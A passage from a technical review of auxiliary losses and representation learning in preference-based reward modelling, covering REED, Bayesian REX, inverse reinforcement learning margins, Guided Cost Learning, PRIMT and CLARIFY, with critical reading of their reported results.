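The number of passes over the recorded steps plays the role of λ and needs tuning. Metcalf and colleagues used 20 passes per round for locomotion from state vectors, but only 10 or 5 for manipulation. REED runs the prediction step before choosing pairs, so it also changes which comparisons the labeller sees, and part of any improvement could come from better-chosen comparisons.

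### How the experiments measure success

The experiments cover three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot must walk and a cheetah-like body must run. They also cover two tasks from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm must press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Synthetic labellers answer all the comparisons. The main labeller, called the oracle, always prefers the segment with the higher true return, and five others are imperfect. Every result is an average over 10 random seeds.

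Metcalf and colleagues score each method by its normalised return. At each point in training, they divide the policy's true return by that of a reference policy that learns from the true reward, then average this ratio over all of training. A policy that earned nothing for the first 40% of training and then matched the reference would score 0.60. The score therefore reflects both learning speed and final performance. It can exceed 1 if the learned reward is easier to learn from than the true one.

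The figures below are for the oracle labeller, with state vectors as input.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Distillation REED, 50 labels | Contrastive REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| cheetah-run | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| quadruped-walk | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 or 0.83 | 0.56 |

The quadruped has two entries because the 2024 paper's results are inconsistent. Its main results table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED, which is below the baseline, and 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.12 for Meta-Reward-Net, a competing method. But the appendix and the workshop paper list that same mean and standard deviation for contrastive REED, and the abstract also reports 83% for REED.

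The most likely explanation is that two cells in the table were swapped. Swapping them back would change the averages over all tasks from 0.64 to 0.69 for contrastive REED and from 0.57 to 0.52 for Meta-Reward-Net. The appendix supports the correction only for REED, because it lists no results for Meta-Reward-Net.

### How many labels REED saves

In the abstract, Metcalf and colleagues claim that REED with 50 labels matches existing approaches with 500 on all three locomotion tasks. The table supports this for the quadruped, at least with the distillation loss. On the other two tasks, REED with 50 labels falls short of PEBBLE with 500.

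The appendix reports PEBBLE's results at intermediate label counts, so linear interpolation gives a rough estimate of how many labels REED saves. On walker-walk, PEBBLE would need about 370 labels to match distillation REED's 0.66 and about 300 to match contrastive REED's 0.62, six to seven times as many as REED used. On cheetah-run, it would need between 170 and 200 labels, about four times as many. On quadruped-walk, it would need about 650 labels to match 0.65 and 950 to match 0.83, or 13 to 19 times as many.

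These ratios are imprecise. The standard deviation between seeds is often above 0.2, which gives each mean a standard error of about 0.07. For the walker and the cheetah, the improvements over PEBBLE at 50 labels are several times larger than that, so the auxiliary loss clearly helps, though it is uncertain how many fewer labels it needs. The ratio also becomes very large wherever extra labels barely help the baseline. PEBBLE's score on the quadruped rises only from 0.38 to 0.56 between 50 and 500 labels, so a modest improvement is equivalent to adding hundreds of labels.

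The saving in labels tends to shrink at higher levels of performance. On cheetah-run, PEBBLE reaches 0.86 with 500 labels, and contrastive REED would need almost 400. On walker-walk, PEBBLE reaches 0.85 with 1,000 labels and contrastive REED with 250. Theory would suggest this pattern, since the auxiliary loss matters most when many encoders fit the labels.

With images as input, REED does better with 50 labels than PEBBLE does with 1,000 on all three locomotion tasks, but the policies are often poor. Contrastive REED with 50 labels scores 0.28 on walker-walk, 0.05 on cheetah-run and 0.53 on the quadruped, while PEBBLE with 1,000 labels scores 0.11, 0.03 and 0.47. The quadruped is the only task where either method reaches half of the reference.

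### Competing ways to save labels

Metcalf and colleagues also compare REED with three other extensions of PEBBLE. SURF uses the reward model to label more pairs and trains on altered copies of the clips. RUNE has the agent explore where the reward networks disagree. Meta-Reward-Net considers the policy's performance when updating the reward model.

At 50 labels, SURF is the strongest of the three on the walker (0.47) and the cheetah (0.55), but both versions of REED beat it. SURF also learns from unlabelled clips, so this suggests that a reward model learns more from them by predicting the next state than by guessing their labels. At 500 labels, REED's advantage disappears on the quadruped, where RUNE, Meta-Reward-Net and both versions of REED all score 1.10. Metcalf and colleagues point out that the four approaches change different parts of the system and could work together, but they did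 not test any combination.

REED's effect also depends on the policy learner. PrefPPO is an older method that learns its policy with a different algorithm. Adding REED to PrefPPO on the quadruped at 50 labels raises the score from 0.68 to 0.90 or 1.2, depending on the loss. But on walker-walk at 200 labels, it lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.78 with the distillation loss and 0.81 with the contrastive loss. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the weaker results with PrefPPO to slow learning, which leaves less variety in the recorded steps.

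The locomotion results in the REED paper do not support its claim that REED helps most when labels contain errors. With a labeller who gets 10% of comparisons wrong, distillation REED improves on PEBBLE by 0.22 on walker-walk at 50 labels, compared with 0.45 when an oracle gives the labels. On the quadruped, the improvement falls from 0.27 to 0.07. The improvement is slightly larger with wrong labels only on cheetah-run. REED usually remains better than PEBBLE when some labels are wrong, but it gives the encoder no way to recognise a wrong label.

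### Collapse in the manipulation tasks

On MetaWorld with state vectors, the distillation version fails completely. The encoder gives every state nearly the same representation and ignores the action. Successive states in these tasks differ very little because the arm moves slowly and much of the scene stays still. Across all recorded states, the average cosine similarity is 0.9. An encoder that outputs a constant therefore loses very little accuracy, and it minimises the distillation loss exactly.

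The contrastive version does not collapse, because a constant representation cannot distinguish the true next state from other states. The distillation version also avoids collapse with image inputs. The average similarity between images is lower, at 0.7, and Metcalf and colleagues trained the image networks to predict five steps ahead instead of one. With images, distillation REED raises the button-pressing score from 0.16 to 0.25 at 2,500 labels and from 0.33 to 0.58 at 20,000.

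Even without collapse, slow dynamics make the prediction task easy to overfit. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, Metcalf and colleagues found that training on the prediction loss at every update of the reward model made it worse at predicting preferences, and that training on it once every five updates worked better. A designer can watch for collapse by measuring how much the representations vary. Overfitting is harder to notice because the prediction loss keeps improving while the preference predictions get worse.

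### What the separate encoders do on their own

REED changes the architecture as well as the loss, so Metcalf and colleagues also tested the separate encoders without the prediction task. They concluded that the new architecture has no meaningful effect. These results with the oracle labeller show that this is true for locomotion but not for manipulation.

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | Separate encoders only | Separate encoders and contrastive loss |
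|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk, 250 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| quadruped-walk, 500 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| button press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| sweep into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Nearly all of the improvement on the walker and the quadruped comes from the prediction loss. On the two manipulation tasks, separate encoders alone do slightly better than the full method, which adds the contrastive loss. The same is true at 5,000 labels, though the differences are small next to standard deviations of about 0.2. The improvement over PEBBLE on these tasks is therefore not evidence that learning dynamics helps.

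For locomotion, the comparison starts at 250 labels, so the improvements at 50 labels, which the abstract relies on, have no matching control. Separate encoders seem unlikely to explain those improvements, since they lowered the walker's score at 250 and 500 labels.

Prediction might help less in MetaWorld because the dynamics there are slow. It might also favour the wrong features, as in the example of the block and the gripper. Locomotion avoids the second problem because both the true reward and the next state depend on how the body moves. No experiment on REED distinguishes between these explanations.

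### Dynamics or regularisation in general

Metcalf and colleagues replaced the prediction task with image augmentation to test whether any extra task on the recorded steps would have helped, simply by keeping the encoder from fitting a handful of labels too closely. The network receives an image and a slightly altered copy, for example with a different crop, and learns to give both the same representation. This task uses the same recorded images and distillation loss as the prediction task, but it contains no information about what happens next.

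On walker-walk from images with 50 labels, augmentation leaves PEBBLE's score at 0.06, whereas distillation REED raises it to 0.18 and contrastive REED to 0.28. With 1,000 labels, augmentation raises the score from 0.11 to 0.46, while distillation REED reaches 0.68 and contrastive REED 0.61. So an extra task without dynamics is useful, but on the walker it helps only with more labels.

The difference is smaller on the other tasks. On the quadruped with 50 labels, augmentation recovers more than half of REED's improvement over PEBBLE (PEBBLE scores 0.28, augmentation 0.43 and distillation REED 0.56). With 500 labels, it nearly matches REED. On cheetah-run with 250 labels, augmentation scores 0.14, which equals contrastive REED and beats distillation REED's 0.07. This contradicts the paper's claim that REED always does better.

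Besides leaving out dynamics, the control trains less of the network than REED does. Augmentation trains only the state encoder, while next-state prediction also trains the action encoder and the layers that combine the two. Part of REED's lead could come from this difference. A closer control would keep the whole architecture and the prediction task but shuffle the next states, so that they no longer matched the states and actions that preceded them.

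Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether REED produces a better reward model or only helps the reward and the policy develop together. They froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. The policies trained on REED's rewards still did better than those trained on PEBBLE's. On the quadruped, with more than 200 labels, they even learned faster than policies trained on the true reward. On the walker, they did slightly worse than policies trained alongside the reward model, which suggests that the reward had partly overfitted to the steps it was trained on. The improvement is therefore in the reward model, although that model may have been trained on better-chosen labels.

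### Bayesian REX: several prediction tasks and a frozen encoder

REED keeps retraining its encoder as new steps arrive, whereas Bayesian REX, an earlier method, trains its encoder once and then freezes it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) designed Bayesian REX to learn Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. The demonstrations come from partly trained agents, and ranking them by the game's true score yields 66 pairwise preferences.

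Training the encoder combines the preference loss with four self-supervised tasks:

- **Inverse dynamics:** predict the action from the representations of two successive states. The network can do this by attending only to the agent's own movement.
- **Forward dynamics:** predict the next representation from the current one and the action, repeatedly for five steps. This requires information about short-term changes in the game.
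- **Temporal distance:** predict how many steps separate two states from the same demonstration, which calls for features that track long-term progress.
- **Autoencoding:** reconstruct the screen from the representation, so that the encoder keeps something of everything visible.

The first three tasks use a single linear layer on top of the encoder, for the same reason as in REED. The encoder outputs 64 features φ(s) for each state s, and Brown and colleagues fix its weights after training. The reward is then w·φ(s), so only the 64 numbers in w remain to be learned.

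Bayesian REX estimates how probable each w is, given the preferences, rather than looking for the single best w. It starts from a random w. At each step, it adds a little noise to the current w and rescales the result to length 1, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. It then computes the Bradley–Terry probability of all 66 preferences under the new w. If this probability is higher than before, it moves to the new w. If it is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the old one. After 200,000 steps, the visited values of w approximate the distribution of rewards that fit the preferences.

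Freezing the encoder makes this fast. The return of a demonstration is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of its features over all steps. Φ stays fixed, so each new w needs only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. The standard Bayesian method, which has to train a policy for each candidate reward, took over ten hours for a single sample.

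Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards outscored the best demonstration in all five games. Brown and colleagues also trained the encoder on the preferences alone and on the self-supervised tasks alone. The average scores were as follows.

| Game | Best demonstration | Preferences only | Self-supervised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,817 | 180 | 5,505 |
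| Breakout | 32 | 390 | 360 | 391 |
| Enduro | 84 | 473 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 674 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 391 | 1,119 |

The self-supervised tasks clearly help in Beam Rider and hurt in Space Invaders, and make little difference in the other three games. When the policy uses the single most probable reward instead of the average reward, preferences alone do better in four of the five games. However, for the combined losses, the ablation table prints the columns for these two rewards in the opposite order from the main results. If the preferences-only columns are also swapped by mistake, the count is three. Each figure averages 30 plays of a game, which accounts for variation between plays but not between training runs.

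The scores for self-supervision alone show the danger of freezing an encoder that has never been trained on preferences. In Enduro, a racing game in which the player must overtake other cars, the policy scores zero, presumably because no weighting of the 64 features captures overtaking. In Space Invaders, Brown and colleagues noticed that the encoder's reconstructions tended to leave out the player's ship. They think the features may still encode the ship because it helps with the inverse dynamics task. Even so, the example shows how a reconstruction loss can neglect small but important details.

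These results don't measure label efficiency, because every version uses the same 66 preferences. Brown and colleagues also didn't remove the four tasks one at a time, so the contribution of dynamics is unknown. Their closest evidence is an anecdote about an earlier version that lacked some of the auxiliary losses. Its Beam Rider policy stayed alive by moving left and right between the enemies' lines of fire, but didn't otherwise play the game.

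The full method has a related weakness in Beam Rider, where it overrates a policy that does nothing but survives until the emulator times out. The policy's true score is zero, but its average predicted return is 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies. The temporal-distance task may contribute by encouraging features that grow with time, but rewards learned from Atari demonstrations generally favour long games anyway.

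The distribution over w reveals the mistake, because the fifth percentile of the idle policy's predicted return is −1,557. In Seaquest it does not, because the idle policy scores well even at the fifth percentile, and Brown and colleagues needed one more ranked demonstration to correct the reward. The method measures uncertainty only about how to weight the features it has, so it cannot detect when the encoder has discarded a feature that matters. Brown and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

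### Newer uses of dynamics in preference learning

*Preference VLM* (2025) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can judge a robot's progress on its task. The method adapts this model to human preferences with a contrastive loss and adds an inverse dynamics loss to keep its performance stable. Without the inverse dynamics loss, the model performs well while human feedback is available but gets worse as the policy improves.

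The proposed explanation is that the labelled clips come from early policies, and later policies behave differently. Recordings of the new behaviour can keep training the encoder after labelling stops. This supports the idea that dynamics losses help most when the data shift, as they also do in PEBBLE because its policy keeps changing. However, removing the loss altogether can't show whether dynamics matter in particular, since another self-supervised task might have had the same effect.

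A dynamics model can also help without shaping the reward network. In the experiments in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, a robot plans with a learned model and uses it to generate clips for the labeller to compare, which requires far fewer interactions with the environment than learning without a model. This benefit differs from REED's because the model supplies new trajectories, while an auxiliary loss changes how the reward network represents existing ones.

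*RENEW* (2026) reverses the relationship and uses preferences to train the dynamics model. A labeller sees two imagined trajectories and picks the more plausible one. For a segment σ, the method adds up the log-probabilities that the model T gives to each transition,

ℓ(σ) = Σ_t log T(next state | state, action)

and puts ℓ in place of the summed reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. The motivating example is a maze in which a faulty model lets the agent pass through walls. Someone asked which trajectory reaches the goal better may choose the one that goes through the wall, and so reinforce the fault. Someone asked which is more realistic will reject it.

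The example also shows a limit of methods such as REED. Predicting the next state improves a reward model only if the recorded transitions are real. If they come from a faulty learned model, the encoder will learn that model's errors, and ordinary preference labels may not correct them.

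## Simulated control: separating good from bad behaviour directly

Predicting the next state teaches an encoder how the environment changes, but not which behaviour is good. Other auxiliary losses build in an assumption about good behaviour, for example that it should score clearly higher than the alternatives. The oldest of these come from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to infer the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing.

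### Why demonstrations need an extra objective

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In every state, the demonstrated action must be worth at least as much as any other. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because it makes all actions worth the same, so demonstrations alone can't rule out a reward that contains no information.

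Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward that makes the demonstrated action better by the widest gap. They maximise

Σ_s [ Q(s, a\*) − max_{a ≠ a\*} Q(s, a) ] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

Here a\* is the demonstrated action, and Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrated policy. The second term penalises the size of the reward because, according to the tutorial *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, smaller rewards make for simpler reward functions. Doubling every reward doubles both terms, so the objective could grow without limit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that capping each reward at some R_max prevents this.

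Suppose a delivery robot at a junction turns left to a depot instead of right to a car park, and the episode ends at either place. With a discount of 0.9, the gap is 0.9 times the difference between the depot's reward and the car park's. If R_max = 1 and λ = 0.5, the best solution gives the depot 1, the car park −1 and the junction 0, since the junction's reward doesn't affect the gap. This matches the account in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, where the penalty leaves the reward non-zero in only a few states. But if λ = 1, the penalty on any reward exceeds what it adds to the gap, and the best solution is zero everywhere again. The car park's negative reward depends on what the objective assumes, since the robot's choice is evidence that the depot is better, but not that the car park is harmful.

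Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, makes the required gap depend on the alternative:

R(demonstrated path) ≥ R(other path) + L(other path)

L measures how far the other path departs from the demonstrated one. On a grid, a path that differs in one square might have to score at least 1 lower than the demonstration, and a path that differs in ten squares at least 10 lower. The method then picks the smallest reward weights that satisfy these conditions, with some allowance for imperfect demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere violates the conditions because it scores all paths the same, while paths close to the demonstration can score only slightly lower. Some reward models for language add a margin for a similar purpose.

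A wide margin doesn't show that the reward is correct. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. That is enough for copying the expert in the same setting, but less reassuring for reusing the reward elsewhere.

### Penalties on the shape of a cost

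Early methods built the reward from a few hand-designed features, which restricted the possible rewards before training began. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) replaced those features with a neural network that takes a robot's state directly as input. The network outputs a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

The method assumes that a demonstrator chooses a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(−c(τ)), where c(τ) is its total cost. Training lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of trajectories that the current policy produces. As the policy improves, its trajectories become harder to tell from the demonstrations, so the cost has to capture finer differences.

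For the task of inserting a peg into a hole, the network has about 16,000 parameters and learns from 20 demonstrations. Finn and colleagues argue that a penalty on the size of the weights is often too weak here, because two weights of equal size can have very different effects on the cost. They add two penalties on the cost itself. The first applies to demonstrations and policy trajectories alike, and favours a cost that changes at a steady rate:

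g_lcr(τ) = Σ_t [ (c(x_{t+1}) − c(x_t)) − (c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1})) ]²

Costs of 9, 6, 3 and 0 over four steps receive no penalty. Costs of 9, 9, 9 and 0 receive a penalty of 81, because the whole drop happens at once. A policy learner gets no guidance from the flat part of the second sequence, which is one reason to prefer the first.

The second penalty applies only to demonstrations and favours steady progress:

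g_mono(τ) = Σ_t [ max(0, c(x_t) − c(x_{t−1}) − 1) ]²

Finn and colleagues describe this penalty as encouraging the cost to fall at every step, but the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1 in a single step. A rise from 2 to 5 gives a penalty of 4. The penalty can be read loosely as a series of weak comparisons between neighbouring states in a demonstration, in which the later state should not be much worse than the earlier one. These comparisons need no labels beyond the demonstration.

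A constant cost incurs neither penalty, so the penalties don't solve the problem Ng and Russell faced. The contrast between demonstrations and policy trajectories has to solve it, and the penalties determine which of the remaining costs is selected.

Finn and colleagues removed one penalty at a time in simulated reaching and peg insertion tasks. The steady-rate penalty improved performance in all four settings, and without it the robot failed to get the peg into the hole. The monotonic penalty helped in three of the four. The number of demonstrations stayed fixed, so the test doesn't measure how many fewer demonstrations are needed with the penalties. The demonstrations also came from a policy trained on a known cost, and its movements may be smoother than a person's.

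The real-robot experiments can't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the competing method used them too. In a task where the robot pours almonds from one cup into another, the policy from Guided Cost Learning got 84.7% of them into the target cup, and the competitor's policy got 10%. That difference must come from something else, most likely the samples that the improving policy supplies. When Finn and colleagues trained new policies on the learned cost alone, the figure fell to 34%, so the penalties had not made the cost reliable enough to reuse.

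Each penalty suits only some tasks. The steady-rate penalty is wrong for tasks where a single instant decides the outcome. For example, a plate is in nearly the same position just before and just after it cracks against a rack, but the cost should jump. Smoothing that jump assigns some of the cost to earlier, harmless steps. Finn and colleagues accept that sharp changes are sometimes preferable, though their own tasks did not need them.

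If the monotonic penalty is taken to require constant progress, it fails whenever good behaviour returns to an earlier state. A walking robot's joints go through the same positions in every stride, and a cost computed from those positions cannot be lower the second time. The same problem arises when a robot fetches a tool and comes back, unless its state records that it now holds the tool. Balancing tasks have no progress to make. Detours around obstacles are fine, however, because the network can learn the length of the remaining path instead of the straight-line distance.

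### Smoothness in a preference predictor

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, use a smoothness penalty with comparisons instead of demonstrations. Their network takes two segments and predicts which one a person would prefer, without computing a reward for either. It learns from between 100 and 500 human labels per task. They noticed that its predictions could swing widely between two almost identical clips, so they pair each segment σ with a copy σ′ shifted by a few steps and add

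ν · (P(σ preferred to σ′) − 0.5)²

where ν is the weight on the penalty. The shifted pairs come from unlabelled recordings.

An ordinary reward model would gain much less from this term. It adds up step rewards, so the steps shared by two overlapping clips cancel in the margin. If a 50-step clip shifts forward by two steps, only the two steps removed and the two added can affect the prediction. The penalty therefore restores some of the structure that An and colleagues gave up when they stopped modelling rewards.

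### PRIMT: edited trajectories and a loss on single steps

Comparisons don't have the problem that the value gap was designed to solve. A reward model that gives every segment the same score has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69 per label, and training can reduce that loss as soon as the labels follow any pattern. It is harder to determine which steps in a segment caused it to be preferred.

In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to answer this question with edited trajectories. Their system builds on PEBBLE, but GPT-4o, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data), compares the segments and provides the labels in place of a person or synthetic labeller. The system asks for one judgement based on the recorded numbers and another based on selected video frames, then combines them with weighted logical rules.

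When the combined judgement clearly favours one trajectory, a language model looks for the steps that made it better. It changes one of them slightly, for instance by delaying the gripper, and smooths two or three steps on either side. The system keeps the edited copy only if the edit is small and the language model judges the copy to be worse. The preference loss then receives an extra term:

L_aux = Σ_t H_t · log(1 + exp(r(s̃_t) − r(s_t))) + Σ_t (1 − H_t) · (r(s_t) − r(s̃_t))²

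Here s_t is a state in the original, s̃_t is the matching state in the edited copy, and H_t is 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere. The first sum favours a higher score for the original at each edited step. The second favours equal scores at all other steps.

When only one step is edited, the auxiliary loss just counts the edited pair again. Suppose the original's three steps score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the edit lowers the middle score to 0.1. The first sum is log(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.51, and the second is zero because the same network gives identical inputs the same score. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the same two trajectories is also 0.51, because the unchanged steps cancel in the margin.

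The loss adds something new in two cases. When an edit covers several steps, the loss compares each step separately, whereas the preference loss compares only the totals. When the mask H_t leaves out the smoothed neighbours, the loss's second sum keeps their scores from drifting apart. The loss also always gives edited pairs more influence on training.

Wang and colleagues tested a version that keeps the edited trajectories but drops the auxiliary loss. On the two tasks where they compared policies, opening a door and picking up an object, this version performed much worse than the full system. They also used R² to measure how well the learned rewards match the true ones. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a prediction no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The results for five manipulation tasks are as follows.

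| Task | Full PRIMT | Edited data without the auxiliary loss | No edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pick up object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Press button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The full system has the best match on every task. The middle column uses the same kind of edited data without the loss, so extra data alone does not explain the improvement. Without the loss, the edited data made the reward worse on two tasks, yet Wang and colleagues conclude from the learning curves for those same tasks that it still helps a little.

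The auxiliary term nearly repeats the preference loss, so it is unclear why it matters this much. The edited pairs may have needed more weight. A useful control would drop the auxiliary loss and count each edited pair several times in the preference loss instead. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the weighting rather than from comparing single steps.

PRIMT also depends on the language model's judgement of which behaviour is better. In one of the paper's examples, the language model makes a trajectory worse by adding a short hesitation before the robot grasps a cube. A person might not mind the pause, but the reward model would still learn to penalise it. The check on the edited copy would probably miss this mismatch, since a language model performs it too.

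The experiments don't address a shortage of labels either. PRIMT allows up to 20,000 labels per task, and the row marked "human" in its cost comparison uses a synthetic labeller. Wang and colleagues report that PRIMT performs almost as well at over 90% lower cost, but they estimate the human cost by multiplying 20,000 labels by 5 to 10 cents each.

### CLARIFY: an embedding that chooses the comparisons

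*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also separates good behaviour from bad, but in a network that never produces a reward. People struggle to rank similar clips, so a labeller may skip a pair, which wastes the query. CLARIFY learns an embedding z, a list of 16 numbers for each segment, to help it find pairs a labeller can rank.

Two contrastive losses shape the embedding. The ambiguity loss moves the two segments of a ranked pair apart and those of a skipped pair together:

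L_amb = −mean over ranked pairs of ‖z₀ − z₁‖ + mean over skipped pairs of ‖z₀ − z₁‖

This loss ignores which segment won. It can also collapse, by giving all the segments in skipped pairs the same embedding. The quadrilateral loss takes two ranked pairs at once, with winners z⁺ and y⁺ and losers z⁻ and y⁻:

L_quad = −mean of [ ‖z⁺ − y⁻‖ + ‖y⁺ − z⁻‖ − ‖z⁺ − y⁺‖ − ‖z⁻ − y⁻‖ ]

The auxiliary loss trains the embedding to place winners near other winners and far from the losers of other pairs. A hundred ranked pairs can be combined two at a time in 4,950 ways, which Mu and colleagues expect to reduce overfitting, although the combinations add no new judgements. One further term trains the embedding to help reconstruct the robot's actions, and another keeps the embedding's length close to 1.

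A segment can win one comparison and lose another, which complicates the quadrilateral loss. If four segments are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the labeller compares 4 with 3 and 2 with 1, the loss pulls the two winners, 4 and 2, together and pushes 2 away from 3. Such distortions can average out over many pairs, and in a test with 1,000 artificial points, the embedding arranged the points smoothly by value. But one of the paper's two theoretical results assumes that winners and losers occupy separate regions, which is impossible if the same segment both wins and loses.

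CLARIFY uses the embedding only to choose queries. It estimates which distances are typical of ranked pairs, favours new pairs at those distances, and then selects from the remaining pairs by disagreement between reward networks, as PEBBLE does. The reward model then trains on the answers with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The contrastive losses are therefore not auxiliary losses for the reward model, and any improvement has to come from the choice of queries. In language reward models, contrastive training instead acts on the representation that produces the score.

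### Better queries or more usable labels

The main experiments use recorded data from seven MetaWorld tasks and two locomotion tasks. A synthetic labeller skips any pair whose true returns are too close. The query limit is 1,000 for each MetaWorld task, 500 for the running cheetah and 200 for the walker. CLARIFY has the best average on each of the nine tasks when the labeller skips fewer pairs, and on eight of them when it skips more.

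Mu and colleagues also varied the number of queries on two tasks, turning a dial and sweeping an object into a target area. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Queries | Dial, CLARIFY | Dial, baseline | Sweep, CLARIFY | Sweep, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 | 77.3 | 50.5 | 68.7 | 56.7 |
| 1,000 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| 2,000 | 77.8 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 63.3 |

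The baseline in this table is probably OPRL, which chooses pairs by disagreement alone, although the paper calls it MR, a plain reward model. In the main results, OPRL scores 57.33 on the dial and 61.00 on sweeping, exactly matching the baseline here, while MR scores only 14.5 and 23.3.

With 500 queries, CLARIFY does better on both tasks than OPRL does with 2,000, partly because the synthetic labeller can answer a larger share of its queries. On the dial task, the labeller could rank 76% of CLARIFY's pairs but only 32% of OPRL's, since networks often disagree about pairs that are nearly tied. If that share holds at every budget, OPRL's 2,000 queries yielded about 630 labels. CLARIFY did better with at most 500, so its pairs were also more informative.

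However, when Mu and colleagues always chose the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on the dial task and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweeping. They suspect that these pairs are too similar, so the labels cover too little of the behaviour.

Removing the contrastive losses shows that they matter to the embedding. On the sweeping task, success was 40.0% with neither loss, 52.8% with the ambiguity loss alone, 62.2% with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68.0% with both. Mu and colleagues describe the version with neither loss as similar to OPRL, but OPRL reaches 61.0% on this task, so using an untrained embedding is worse here than using none. The full method's 28-point gain over the version with neither loss therefore overstates its benefit over existing query selection, which is 7 points.

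A small study used human labellers on the walking task, with three runs per method and 100 queries per run. Policies trained with CLARIFY reached an average return of 421, compared with 266 for OPRL. The labellers could rank 63% of CLARIFY's pairs, and 87% of those rankings agreed with the true reward. For OPRL, the figures were 53% and 67%. So 100 queries gave about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones with CLARIFY, and about 36 correct and 18 wrong with OPRL. That difference in labels would be enough to produce a better reward model without any change to its loss. But Mu and colleagues did the labelling themselves, following written rules that put stability first, then speed, then posture. Those are the components of the simulator's reward, so people with a looser idea of good walking might agree with it less often.

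## Language reward models that contrast preferred and dispreferred sequences

A contrastive loss can train a language reward model's own encoder, whereas CLARIFY uses contrastive losses only to choose queries. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) tested this on mathematics problems and conversations. They adapted the idea from robot control, where a contrastive loss can train a value function without rewards.

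### Similarity as a value function

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that must reach a goal state, such as a puck lying on a target. It defines the reward for each step as the probability that the next state is the goal, multiplied by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The Q-value of an action (its expected discounted reward) then equals the probability of finding the agent at the goal at a random later time, with each step γ times as likely to be picked as the one before it.

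A network can estimate this probability by learning to classify pairs. One encoder represents the current state and action as φ(s, a), another represents a later state as ψ(s_f), and their inner product f measures similarity. In a positive pair, the later state really followed the action, after a random delay. In a negative pair, it comes from a random point in the data. Training maximises

log σ(f(s, a, s_f⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s_f⁻)))

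where σ is the sigmoid function. The best possible classifier has

f\*(s, a, s_f) = log [ p(s_f | s, a) / p(s_f) ]

so exp(f\*) is the Q-value divided by how common the goal state is in the data. Suppose the puck lies on the target in 5% of all sampled later states. If a push leads there 30% of the time, the ratio is 6 and f\* is 1.8. If waiting leads there 10% of the time, the ratio is 2 and f\* is 0.7. The agent should push, and dividing by 5% doesn't affect the choice because it applies to both actions.

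The result holds only if the delays follow the discounted distribution, the negative states are independent of the current state and action, f can take any value, and training finds the best classifier. Even then, the Q-value describes the mixture of policies that collected the data, which may be far from the best policy for the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that choosing actions by f approximately improves the policy, but the proof covers only finite sets of states and actions and requires discarding some training examples, which could hurt performance in practice.

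On image-based control tasks, their method beat a standard agent trained with an added reconstruction or contrastive loss. Nath and colleagues instead add a contrastive loss to reward model training, because the model still needs preference labels to determine what counts as a good goal.

### Contrasting tokens from two responses

A language model produces a hidden state h at each token, a list of 4,096 numbers that depends on all the text so far. The reward head turns the hidden state at the last token into the response's score. For each preference label, Nath and colleagues add the following steps:

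1. They pick two random tokens from the preferred response. The earlier one is the source and the later one is the positive goal.
2. They pick another source from anywhere in the preferred response, and a negative goal from anywhere in the dispreferred response.
3. They compute the cosine similarity between the hidden states of each source and its goal, which gives f⁺ for the positive pair and f⁻ for the negative pair.
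4. They average the contrastive loss over the batch and add it, with weight λ, to the Bradley–Terry loss.

The paper prints the contrastive loss as log σ(f⁺) + log(1 − σ(f⁻)), which is a quantity to maximise. Minimising it would push the positive pair apart and pull the negative pair together. With the sign corrected, the contrastive loss is

L_con = −log σ(f⁺) − log(1 − σ(f⁻))

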